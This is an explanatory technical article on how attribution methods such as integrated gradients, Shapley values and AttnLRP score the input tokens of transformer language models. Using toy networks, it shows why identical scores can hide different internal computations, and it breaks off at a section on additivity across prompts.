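# What attribution scores leave out about the computation inside transformers

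## Hidden states and how relevance scores are computed

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as a text, and computes a prediction from it, such as the next word. Nearly all large language models are transformers. To explain a single prediction, attribution methods give each part of the input a number, called an attribution score or relevance score, for how much that part contributed to the output. For a language model, the parts are tokens (words or pieces of words), and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the prompt.

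The scores relate the prompt to the prediction. A model like GPT-3 has 96 layers between the two, and each layer changes the vectors that the next one receives.

### One prompt, layer by layer

After the prompt "The key to the cabinets", the next word should be "is", because the subject is "key". But the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural, and a model that gets the agreement wrong will produce "are". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, uses this error as a debugging exercise. The steps below are those of the decoder-only design used in GPT and Llama, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

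The model first splits the prompt into tokens. Suppose each word here is one token, so there are five positions. The model looks up a vector for each token in a learned table called the embedding matrix. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, the vector at the last position represents "cabinets" and contains no information about "key". Each layer then produces a new vector at each position, called the hidden state and written $h_i^{(l)}$ for position $i$ after layer $l$.

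A layer consists of two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, by means of several attention heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$ (later positions are out of reach) and outputs a weighted sum:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV}$$

The learned matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the state at $j$, and in what form. To calculate the weights, the head separately takes the product of a "query" vector computed at $i$ and a "key" vector computed at $j$, and the softmax function turns these products into positive numbers that add up to 1. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that the calculation of which position a head copies from is separable from the calculation of what it copies.

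The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. So for the singular "key" to influence the verb, attention has to carry the information that it is singular to the last position, either directly or through a word in between.

Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it:

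$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$$

The MLP block's input is the state after attention has added its output. Modern models also normalise the vector (rescale it to a standard size) before each block, a step the formula leaves out.

A hidden state is a running sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier blocks have added at that position. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets distant layers exchange information. What one block adds stays in the sum until another block removes it, so an early contribution can be large in the middle of the network and gone by the end. The same researchers saw hints that some neurons and heads remove earlier contributions by adding the negative of what is already there.

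After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final state is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit splits into a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the embedding. This split is only a partial explanation, because each term measures only what a block added directly to the logit, and what it added depended on all the blocks before it.

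Forward dynamics refers to how hidden states change from layer to layer while the model processes one input. For the five-token prompt, a 96-layer model computes 480 hidden states after the embeddings, whereas an input attribution consists of five numbers, one per token.

### From one output to a score for every token

Every method explains a single number, $f(x)$, where $x$ stands for the token embeddings. This number can be the logit of the predicted token, its probability, or the difference between two logits. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit of the verb form the model predicts minus the logit of the opposite form. A token can raise the logit of "is" by making a verb more likely in general, so subtracting the logit of "are" isolates what favours the singular. The gradient methods and relevance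 propagation give a number for each coordinate of each embedding, and a token's score is the sum of the numbers for its embedding.

**Gradient times input** is the cheapest option. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a coordinate changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the coordinate's value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, gradient times input recovers each term of the sum exactly, and the scores add up to the output. They don't add up in a transformer, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traced this failure to the attention heads and the normalisation layers. Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the vector leaves the result the same. The slope along the vector's direction is therefore close to zero, and gradient times input measures that slope. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024)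 reports that, under common settings, 99% of the score vanishes at such a layer.

There is a more basic problem, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrated in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, and since $x$ is the only input, it accounts for the whole increase. Yet the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. The function has saturated, and a method that looks only at the slope at the end point misses the earlier rise.

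**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects the slope along the whole way. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and follows the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the path passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is ½ and the score is $2 \times ½ = 1$, which equals the change in the output along the path.

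That the score equals the change in output is no accident. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its derivative is the sum over all inputs of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the slope for that input. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$ on one side and the sum of all the scores on the other:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property, called completeness, makes each score a share of a definite amount. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores.

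In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and each point requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the true value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to the right total and using more points if they don't. For the toy function, more points bring the sum closer to the right total. If the slope at the kink is taken as 0, 20 evenly spaced points give 0.9 and 200 give 0.99.

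For text, the same paper recommends an all-zero embedding as the baseline, although no real token has that embedding. The reason given is that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. Bau Lab lists padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text as alternatives. The choice of baseline is part of the question being asked, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, since only the second has changed. Both answers are complete and correct for their baseline.

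**Occlusion** uses no gradients. It removes or masks one token, runs the model again, and takes the drop in output as that token's score. This is easy to understand and works on any model, but the scores may not add up to the output. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1 and the total is twice the output. The total can also be too low. When two tokens carry the same information and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

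**Shapley values** repair this by testing a token in every possible company. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present and baseline values stand in for the rest. The score of token $i$, out of $n$ tokens in the set $N$, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

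The bracket is what token $i$ adds when it joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so the score is the gain from adding token $i$, averaged over all orders. For $x_1 x_2$, each input gets a score of ½, and in general the scores are complete.

The number of subsets to evaluate doubles with every token, and Sarpong and Commey call the exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Sampling a limited number of subsets or orders takes less computation, but still a lot. Achtibat and colleagues ran one such approximation, KernelSHAP, only on image models because it required too much computation on larger language models.

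These methods can all satisfy completeness and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

### Relevance propagation

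Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes backward through the network one operation at a time, dividing the output among each operation's inputs. Researchers first used it to find which pixels had led an image classifier to its answer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early adaptation to transformers and used LRP to score attention heads. In its full form, LRP also covers the MLP blocks, which attention rollout leaves out because it only multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

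The starting amount is the chosen output, for instance a logit. At each layer LRP hands every neuron's share down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each had contributed in the forward pass. If a neuron computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and holds relevance $R_j$, then its inputs receive

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, with the same sign as $z_j$, that prevents division by zero. Say two inputs contribute 5 and −1 to a neuron whose value is 4 and whose relevance is 2. They receive 2.5 and −0.5. The total is still 2, and this is the conservation rule of LRP: the relevance in each layer adds up to the same amount, all the way down to the tokens. It amounts to completeness with a baseline output of zero. Where a single number passes through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, its relevance passes through unchanged.

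These rules are not enough for some operations in transformers. An attention head multiplies attention weights by vectors, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* treats the weights as constants, so it assigns all the relevance to the content that the head copied and none to the queries and keys that determined where the head copied from. A token that steered a head toward "key" and away from "cabinets" therefore receives no relevance for that effect.

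AttnLRP, the version by Achtibat and colleagues, is an attempt to close this gap with three further rules:

- When two numbers multiply, each receives half the relevance. This is the Shapley answer for a product with baseline zero, the same ½ and ½ as in the example above.
- At the softmax, input $x_i$ with softmax output $s_i$ receives $x_i\,(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j)$, where the $R$ on the right are the relevances arriving from above. This is gradient times input applied to that one step. It does not conserve the total. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by pointing out that softmax gives $1/N$ for each of $N$ inputs even when all of them are zero, so some of its output belongs to no input.
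- A normalisation layer passes relevance through unchanged, as if the number by which it divides were a constant. That avoids the 99% loss.

Arras and colleagues then showed that AttnLRP scores can be computed as gradient times input, using an altered gradient. The programmer leaves the forward pass as it is, but changes a few operations so that the backward pass treats some quantities as constants and halves the gradient at products. On one BERT model and one Llama model, this ran between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the original software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same shortcut for forecasting models, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) takes its rules for scoring tokens from AttnLRP.

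Conservation holds less strictly in real models than in theory. The constant terms $b_j$ absorb some relevance, and Arras and colleagues note that the token scores add up to exactly the logit only when all such terms are set to zero. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP for transformers also violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order.

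The extra rules do affect the result. Arras and colleagues tested several methods on sentences like the one about the key, and counted how often the verb's true subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP succeeded in 88% of cases and gradient times input in 37%, against 24% for random scores. On GPT2-small, gradient times input did no better than chance, and AttnLRP succeeded in 71% of cases, against 87% for a related method called ALTI-Logit. The researchers could not explain why the ranking changes between model families. The test is also limited because it compares the scores with English grammar, and a model may find the right verb by some other cue.

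Costs differ far more than accuracy does. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens they look like this, where a forward pass is one run of the model and a backward pass is one gradient computation:

| Method | Extra choices | Scores add up to | Work for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | no fixed total | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | baseline, number of points | $f(x) - f(x')$ | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
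| Occlusion | what replaces a removed token | no fixed total | 1,001 forward passes |
| Shapley values | what replaces absent tokens | $f(x) - f(x')$ | $2^{1000}$ forward passes if exact, about 1,000 per sampled order |
| AttnLRP | a rule for each type of operation | $f(x)$, less what constants and softmax absorb | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

### Three questions that share a word

This field uses its terms loosely, and "attribution" can refer to at least three different questions. Arras and colleagues say they use "relevance", "contribution", "attribution" and "importance score" interchangeably. Methods also differ in what they score. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) is about attribution to components, meaning parts of the network, rather than to tokens.

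The methods above address which inputs mattered. For the prompt about the cabinets, they produce five scores, and we would hope to see a high score at "key".

Token scores don't show what a hidden state contains, such as whether the state at the last position, halfway through the network, already represents a singular subject. To find out, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. Arras and colleagues caution that probing is correlational for this reason.

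Researchers generally need an intervention to find which internal parts caused the output. For example, one attention head may carry the subject's grammatical number to the last position, or several heads may do so together. In activation patching, one such intervention, researchers replace a part's output with its value from another run and measure how the prediction changes.

What a hidden state encodes, which tokens an output is attributed to, and how the model computed that output are separate questions. A probe may find "singular" in a hidden state even if no later layer uses that information. The token "key" may get a high score whether a single head copies its grammatical number directly or the information passes through several positions and layers. LRP makes the distinction least clear, because it also scores every neuron it passes through on its way back to the tokens. But those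 scores follow from its rules for dividing relevance, not from changing neurons and observing the effect.

Ferrando and colleagues organise their survey around a similar distinction, between methods that localise the causes of a prediction and methods that decode what hidden states represent. They put scores for inputs and scores for components in the first group. Bau Lab separates the two, and tells students that input attribution shows what the model used, "not how it was processed internally". Sundararajan and colleagues made the same distinction in 2017, when they wrote in their conclusion that they had not addressed the interactions between input features or "the logic employed by the network".

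## Why the same scores fit different internal computations

Impossibility theorems limit how well attribution scores can describe even the inputs. A heatmap that gave each token's exact contribution would still not show how the model computed its output, because a token's score is a total over everything that happened between that token and the output, and many different computations can produce the same totals.

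### A sum over paths

A token can affect the output by many routes, through attention heads and MLP blocks or past them along the residual stream. The chain rule of calculus determines how the gradient combines these routes. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, write it in this form:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p}\ \prod_{(j,k) \in p} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_j}$$

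The $v$'s are the intermediate values the network computes, and $p$ runs over every path of operations from $x_i$ to the output. Each path contributes the product of the derivatives of its steps, and the gradient is the sum of these products.

Take two blocks in a row, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be their Jacobians, the matrices that say how a small change in a block's input changes its output. Each block adds its output to its input, so the derivative across both is

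$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

The four terms are four paths: past both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths. A 96-layer model has 192 blocks and therefore $2^{192}$ paths, about $6 \times 10^{57}$, without counting heads and positions separately.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, merges these paths wherever they meet. One backward pass is therefore enough, but the result does not show how much each path contributed. A gradient of 2 can come from a single path that contributes 2, from two paths that contribute 1 each, or from one path that contributes 50 and another that contributes −48. As Du and colleagues point out, the sum does not even show whether a few paths dominate the rest. Integrated gradients cannot recover this information, since it only averages such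 sums over points between the baseline and the input.

### Two networks with the same scores

A small example shows exactly what is lost. An input has two positions, with the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a two-layer network must compute $2x_1 + x_2$ at the last position. Each position has a hidden state with two coordinates, which starts as $(x_1, 0)$ at the first position and $(0, x_2)$ at the last. The output is the sum of the two coordinates at the last position after layer 2.

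The job takes two operations. An attention head copies the first coordinate from the first position to the last, and an MLP block adds the first coordinate to itself, which doubles it. Network A copies in layer 1 and doubles in layer 2. Network B doubles in layer 1 and copies in layer 2. For $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the hidden states are:

| | A, first position | A, last position | B, first position | B, last position |
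|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After layer 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After layer 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |

(An MLP block works on every position, so in layer 2 Network A also doubles the original $x_1$ at the first position. The output ignores it.)

Both networks start from the same states, end in the same states and output 3. Only the states after layer 1 differ. At that point, the last position in Network A already holds $x_1$, not yet doubled, while the last position in Network B holds no information about $x_1$.

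The slope of $2x_1 + x_2$ is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ everywhere, so gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 1. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 averages the same constant slopes and gives the same scores. Occlusion does too, because setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it from 3 to 2. Shapley values are also 2 and 1, because neither input affects how much the other adds, and LRP gives the same result. These scores are correct for both networks, so nobody could tell from them which network produced the output.

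Each network has two paths from $x_1$ to the output, but the order of the steps differs. In Network A, $x_1$ is copied first, then goes through the MLP block or bypasses it. In Network B, it goes through or around the MLP block before it is copied. Each path has a derivative of 1, so the sum is 2 in both networks. Replacing a hidden state after layer 1 would distinguish the networks, which is the idea behind activation patching.

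Paths can also cancel. Suppose layer 1 copies $x_1$ to the last position, as in Network A, but the MLP block in layer 2 subtracts the first coordinate instead of doubling it. The state at the last position goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and back to (0, 1), and the output is simply $x_2$. The two paths from $x_1$ contribute +1 and −1, so its score is 0. A network that never moved $x_1$ would get the same scores, 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The zero correctly reflects that $x_1$ has no effect on the output, but it doesn't show that the network copied $x_1$ and then subtracted it.

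In real transformers, later components can erase an earlier component's output from the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later points in a four-layer language model. The output of one first-layer head stayed fully present until the third layer's attention block, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from these six heads, 91% of it was still present after that block, compared with 12% in a normal run. Any component in between can read and use the output before the erasure.

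The erasure also misleads people who score a component by what it adds directly to the logits. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appears by this score to favour "bottom" over "top". The score hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, so the head was not using the prompt to choose the word. They studied one head in one small model, and how common such erasure is in larger models is still unknown.

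### Implementation invariance

Integrated gradients gives Networks A and B the same scores by design. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that an attribution method should give identical scores to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They call this requirement implementation invariance. Integrated gradients meets it because the formula contains only the input, the baseline and the derivatives of $f$, and networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives. Occlusion and Shapley values meet it because they use only the networks' outputs.

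The argument for the requirement is that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, not to the computation between them. A network may also have more parameters than its function needs, so training can end at different parameter values that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it undesirable for the scores to depend on which values training reached.

That is a good argument if the question is about inputs. But if the scores depend only on $f$, two networks that compute the same $f$ get the same scores on every prompt, and collecting more heatmaps will not distinguish them.

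Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to show that only one family of methods always gives the same scores to networks that compute the same function, while also satisfying completeness, linearity and a zero score for inputs that the function ignores. These methods integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. Anyone who wants all four properties must therefore accept scores that don't depend on how the network computes its function.

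Researchers still treat implementation invariance as a virtue. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its scores depend "only on the input-output behavior" of the model. Sarpong and Commey include the property among the axioms they use to compare methods. They define attribution as the "narrow problem" of dividing up a single prediction, and their survey mostly leaves out mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside networks.

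This invariance is limited in language models because the scores are computed on embeddings, which each model learns. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that functionally equivalent networks with different embeddings can get different attributions, and that all methods working in an embedding space share this limitation. Two models could also agree on every possible text but differ on the vectors between text embeddings, and integrated gradients follows a straight path through those vectors. The scores would then differ, but the difference wouldn't describe what the later layers do.

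Trained networks that behave similarly can differ inside. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. Each prompt mentioned two people and then repeated one name, so the correct continuation was the other name. All ten models were 91 to 99% accurate. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with their outputs on a second prompt that had a different answer. They concluded that these heads carried the answer if the model switched to the second prompt's answer on more than 90% of prompt pairs. Two runs needed one head, four needed two and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five.

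The mechanism also changed during training with little effect on accuracy. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

These models have similar accuracy but are not strictly equivalent, so their token scores may differ. To get exact equivalence, He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback between its units and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities at a chosen delay. They proved that no number of trials can tell the two apart if each trial only sets the input and reads the output at that delay. Recording a single internal unit gives 20-to-1 odds in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials.

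### The step that has no token

A list of token scores cannot show a step in which a model computes something that is not in the prompt and then uses it. The best-known example comes from a study in which a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" through an internal representation of Texas, a word the prompt did not contain.

Completeness makes this worse. Suppose the model computes an intermediate quantity $z$ from two tokens and the output depends only on $z$. The chain rule gives

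$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

so the effect of $z$ goes entirely into the scores of the tokens that produced it. Those scores already add up to the full change in output, and nothing remains for $z$. Adding it to the list would count the same amount twice. A model that had memorised "Austin" as the answer for "Dallas" and a model that first worked out the state could therefore both give "Dallas" a high score, although they would fail on different questions.

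Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a neuron in an MLP block that was relevant to their model's prediction of "Arctic" after the prompt "Ice bears live in the". The score didn't show what the neuron represented. The researchers identified the concept as cold by collecting the texts that activated the neuron most, which contained words such as "coldest", "freezing" and "winter". They then showed that the prediction depended on the neuron by disabling it and activating others, which changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

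### Relevance at every layer

LRP is the best counterexample to the argument so far, because its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. It also assigns relevance to every hidden state as it works backward from the output to the tokens.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4 to show that AttnLRP scores can depend on the order of multiplication. The output is 24, and AttnLRP halves the relevance at each product. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, then $x_3$ receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, then $x_1$ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. Occlusion gives 24 to every input in both cases. Attention without a softmax can also be computed in two orders, multiplying either the queries by the keys first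 or the keys by the values first. In a small model of this kind, trained on handwritten digits, the paper found that the two orders gave scores that were not fully correlated.

LRP scores therefore contain some information about the implementation, but it is hard to use. Someone who sees scores of 6, 6 and 12 can't tell whether the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first or computes a different function that relies more on $x_3$. LRP also gives identical token scores to Networks A and B, which differ internally.

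The dependence can also be misleading. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) starts from an image classifier in which some regions of the image have no connection to the output. It then inserts a layer where signals from those regions cancel. The function stays the same, but a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions now assigns nearly all the relevance to those regions. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) treats this dependence as a defect and removes it by rewriting the network in a standard form before computing scores.

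The relevance of hidden states is a better reply, and it distinguishes Network A from Network B. After layer 1, the relevances add up to 3 in both networks. In Network A, the full 3 is at the last position, while in Network B, the first position has 2 and the last has 1. LRP thus shows where the contribution of $x_1$ was halfway through the network.

Relevance does not show what the hidden state contained. For example, Network C has a head that doubles $x_1$ while copying it and a second layer that adds nothing. After layer 1, the last position holds (2, 1) in Network C and (1, 1) in Network A, but the relevance of its two coordinates is 2 and 1 in both networks. This is because relevance divides up the final output, and $x_1$ accounts for 2 of that output whether it is doubled before or after this point. Scoring the MLP block in layer 2 separately would reveal the difference, since the block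 gets 1 in Network A and 0 in Network C. In the cancellation example, the copied $x_1$ has a relevance of 0 even while it is in the hidden state.

The backward pass can also start from a chosen unit inside the network. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) does this in an image classifier, tracing a unit that responds to animals on branches back to lower-level units for feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures. This describes part of the computation and can include concepts that are not inputs. People still have to label each unit by looking at the images that activate it.

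### Splitting the sum and moving the target

Attribution scores lose this information because the calculation sums over paths and measures effects only on a single number, the final output. Researchers can change both of these choices and still use gradients.

Du and colleagues replaced the sum over paths with a maximum. The new algorithm finds the single strongest path, and its running time scales with network size as ordinary backpropagation's does. In the cancellation example, it would return +1 for $x_1$, where the gradient is 0. On 670 sentences that test subject–verb agreement, the strongest path from the subject in a six-layer BERT model mostly bypassed the attention blocks until the last layer, where it ran through attention and 76% of the gradient went through the keys. This suggests that the subject mattered largely by affecting where the heads copied from, which a token score would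 not have shown. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the gradient did not spread over more paths as the task got harder.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, had earlier split integrated gradients by path. They studied sentences of the form "the farmer that the … love is/are". When the subject was singular, the influence of "that" followed the same route as the subject's, through the same head in the last layer, as if "that" were a singular pronoun. When the subject was plural, the influence of "that" joined the subject's position one layer earlier through a different head, which fits its correct role as a clause marker. BERT may therefore use an ungrammatical shortcut when it happens to favour the correct verb number. The method searches greedily, adding one step at a time, and Du and colleagues caution that this kind of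 approximation can miss the strongest paths.

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) changes the target instead. It applies integrated gradients to one layer at a time to explain how far a hidden state is from its baseline value. For the last position after layer 1 in the toy networks, with baseline 0, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score about 0.71 in Network A, and they score 0 and 1 in Network B. These scores show that only Network A has moved $x_1$ to the last position by the end of layer 1. They don't show what the head wrote there, because a distance has no direction.

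Even full access to the internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour of the same network, and several algorithms fitted it equally well. Token scores raise a different problem, because they don't determine which network produced them. The hidden states after layer 1 are enough to tell Networks A and B apart.

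## How far the scores can be trusted about inputs

A high score at "key" suggests that a different word there would have changed the verb. People in many fields draw such conclusions from attribution scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials whose researchers took near-zero Shapley values as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The paper proves that such conclusions do not follow in general, even from perfectly computed scores.

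### From a score to a changed input

Suppose someone wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its present value. They see only the attribution scores and must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Two numbers measure how good their decision rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. A coin flip gets ½ and ½, and a rule that always rejects gets 0 and 1. According to the theorem, any rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method obeys

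$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

which is no better than guessing. Linear means here that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is what its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most common form of Shapley values, are both complete and linear. LRP falls outside the theorem, because its scores depend on the implementation as well as on the function.

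The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small interval around the feature's value, as an all-zero baseline usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave as either hypothesis requires near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't meet it, and for them the scores are reliable.

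The idea of the proof fits into one dimension. For a function of a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - f(x')$, so the score depends on the function's values at two points only. Take $x = 1$, baseline 0 and $\delta = 0.2$, and join the values in each row with straight lines:

| Model | Output at 0 | at 0.8 | at 1 | at 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
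| Falling near 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three models have the same output and score at $x = 1$, but each responds differently to a small change in the input. The general proof uses the same construction for any pair of hypotheses. It fixes the desired behaviour near the input, then sets the slope further out so that the output at the baseline produces the desired score. Two models can also behave identically around the input and get different scores.

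The zeros in the table are correct, because the output at 1 equals the output at 0, but we can't infer the output at 0.9 or 1.1 from them.

The plain gradient does distinguish the three models, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change. It is a poor guide to larger changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other data. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function can bend right after that point. The gradient becomes informative once the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are low. SHAP scores are likewise uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but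 informative about shallow ones. These results are for tabular data, and they suggest that the user needs to know something about the model beforehand, whichever formula produces the scores.

Attribution formulas also give more similar scores when the model has low curvature. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if a method is complete and linear and gives zero to features the model ignores, its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the model's maximum curvature limits the size of that remainder. So where the model is nearly linear and the scores are most trustworthy, gradient times input gives almost the same scores with a single backward pass.

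The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, which training may never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method beat chance on the images. None of the networks was a language model, and a feature in the image tests was a single pixel, which carries far less meaning than a word. The experiments show that the failure occurs in ordinary trained networks, but they do not measure how often it occurs with tokens.

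Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then ask the model directly. To find out whether an output is sensitive to a feature, one can try random values of the feature within the range of interest and see if the output moves. Let $L$ be the steepest slope the model can have and $\varepsilon$ the smallest change that matters. The probability of missing a sensitive feature after $n$ tries is then

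$$\left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five tries are enough to detect a sensitive feature more than 90% of the time. Ten features that vary together require roughly 20,000 tries, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, and the requirement grows exponentially with the number of features. But many questions about a prompt are much narrower. To learn whether the verb in the prompt about the cabinets depends on "key" being singular, one can replace "key" with "keys" and run the model once more.

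### Why token scores do not add up across prompts

Completeness means that the scores add up for one prompt. It is tempting to go further and expect that removing a token will lower the output by that token's score. This treats the model as additive, with a fixed weight $w$ for each token:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

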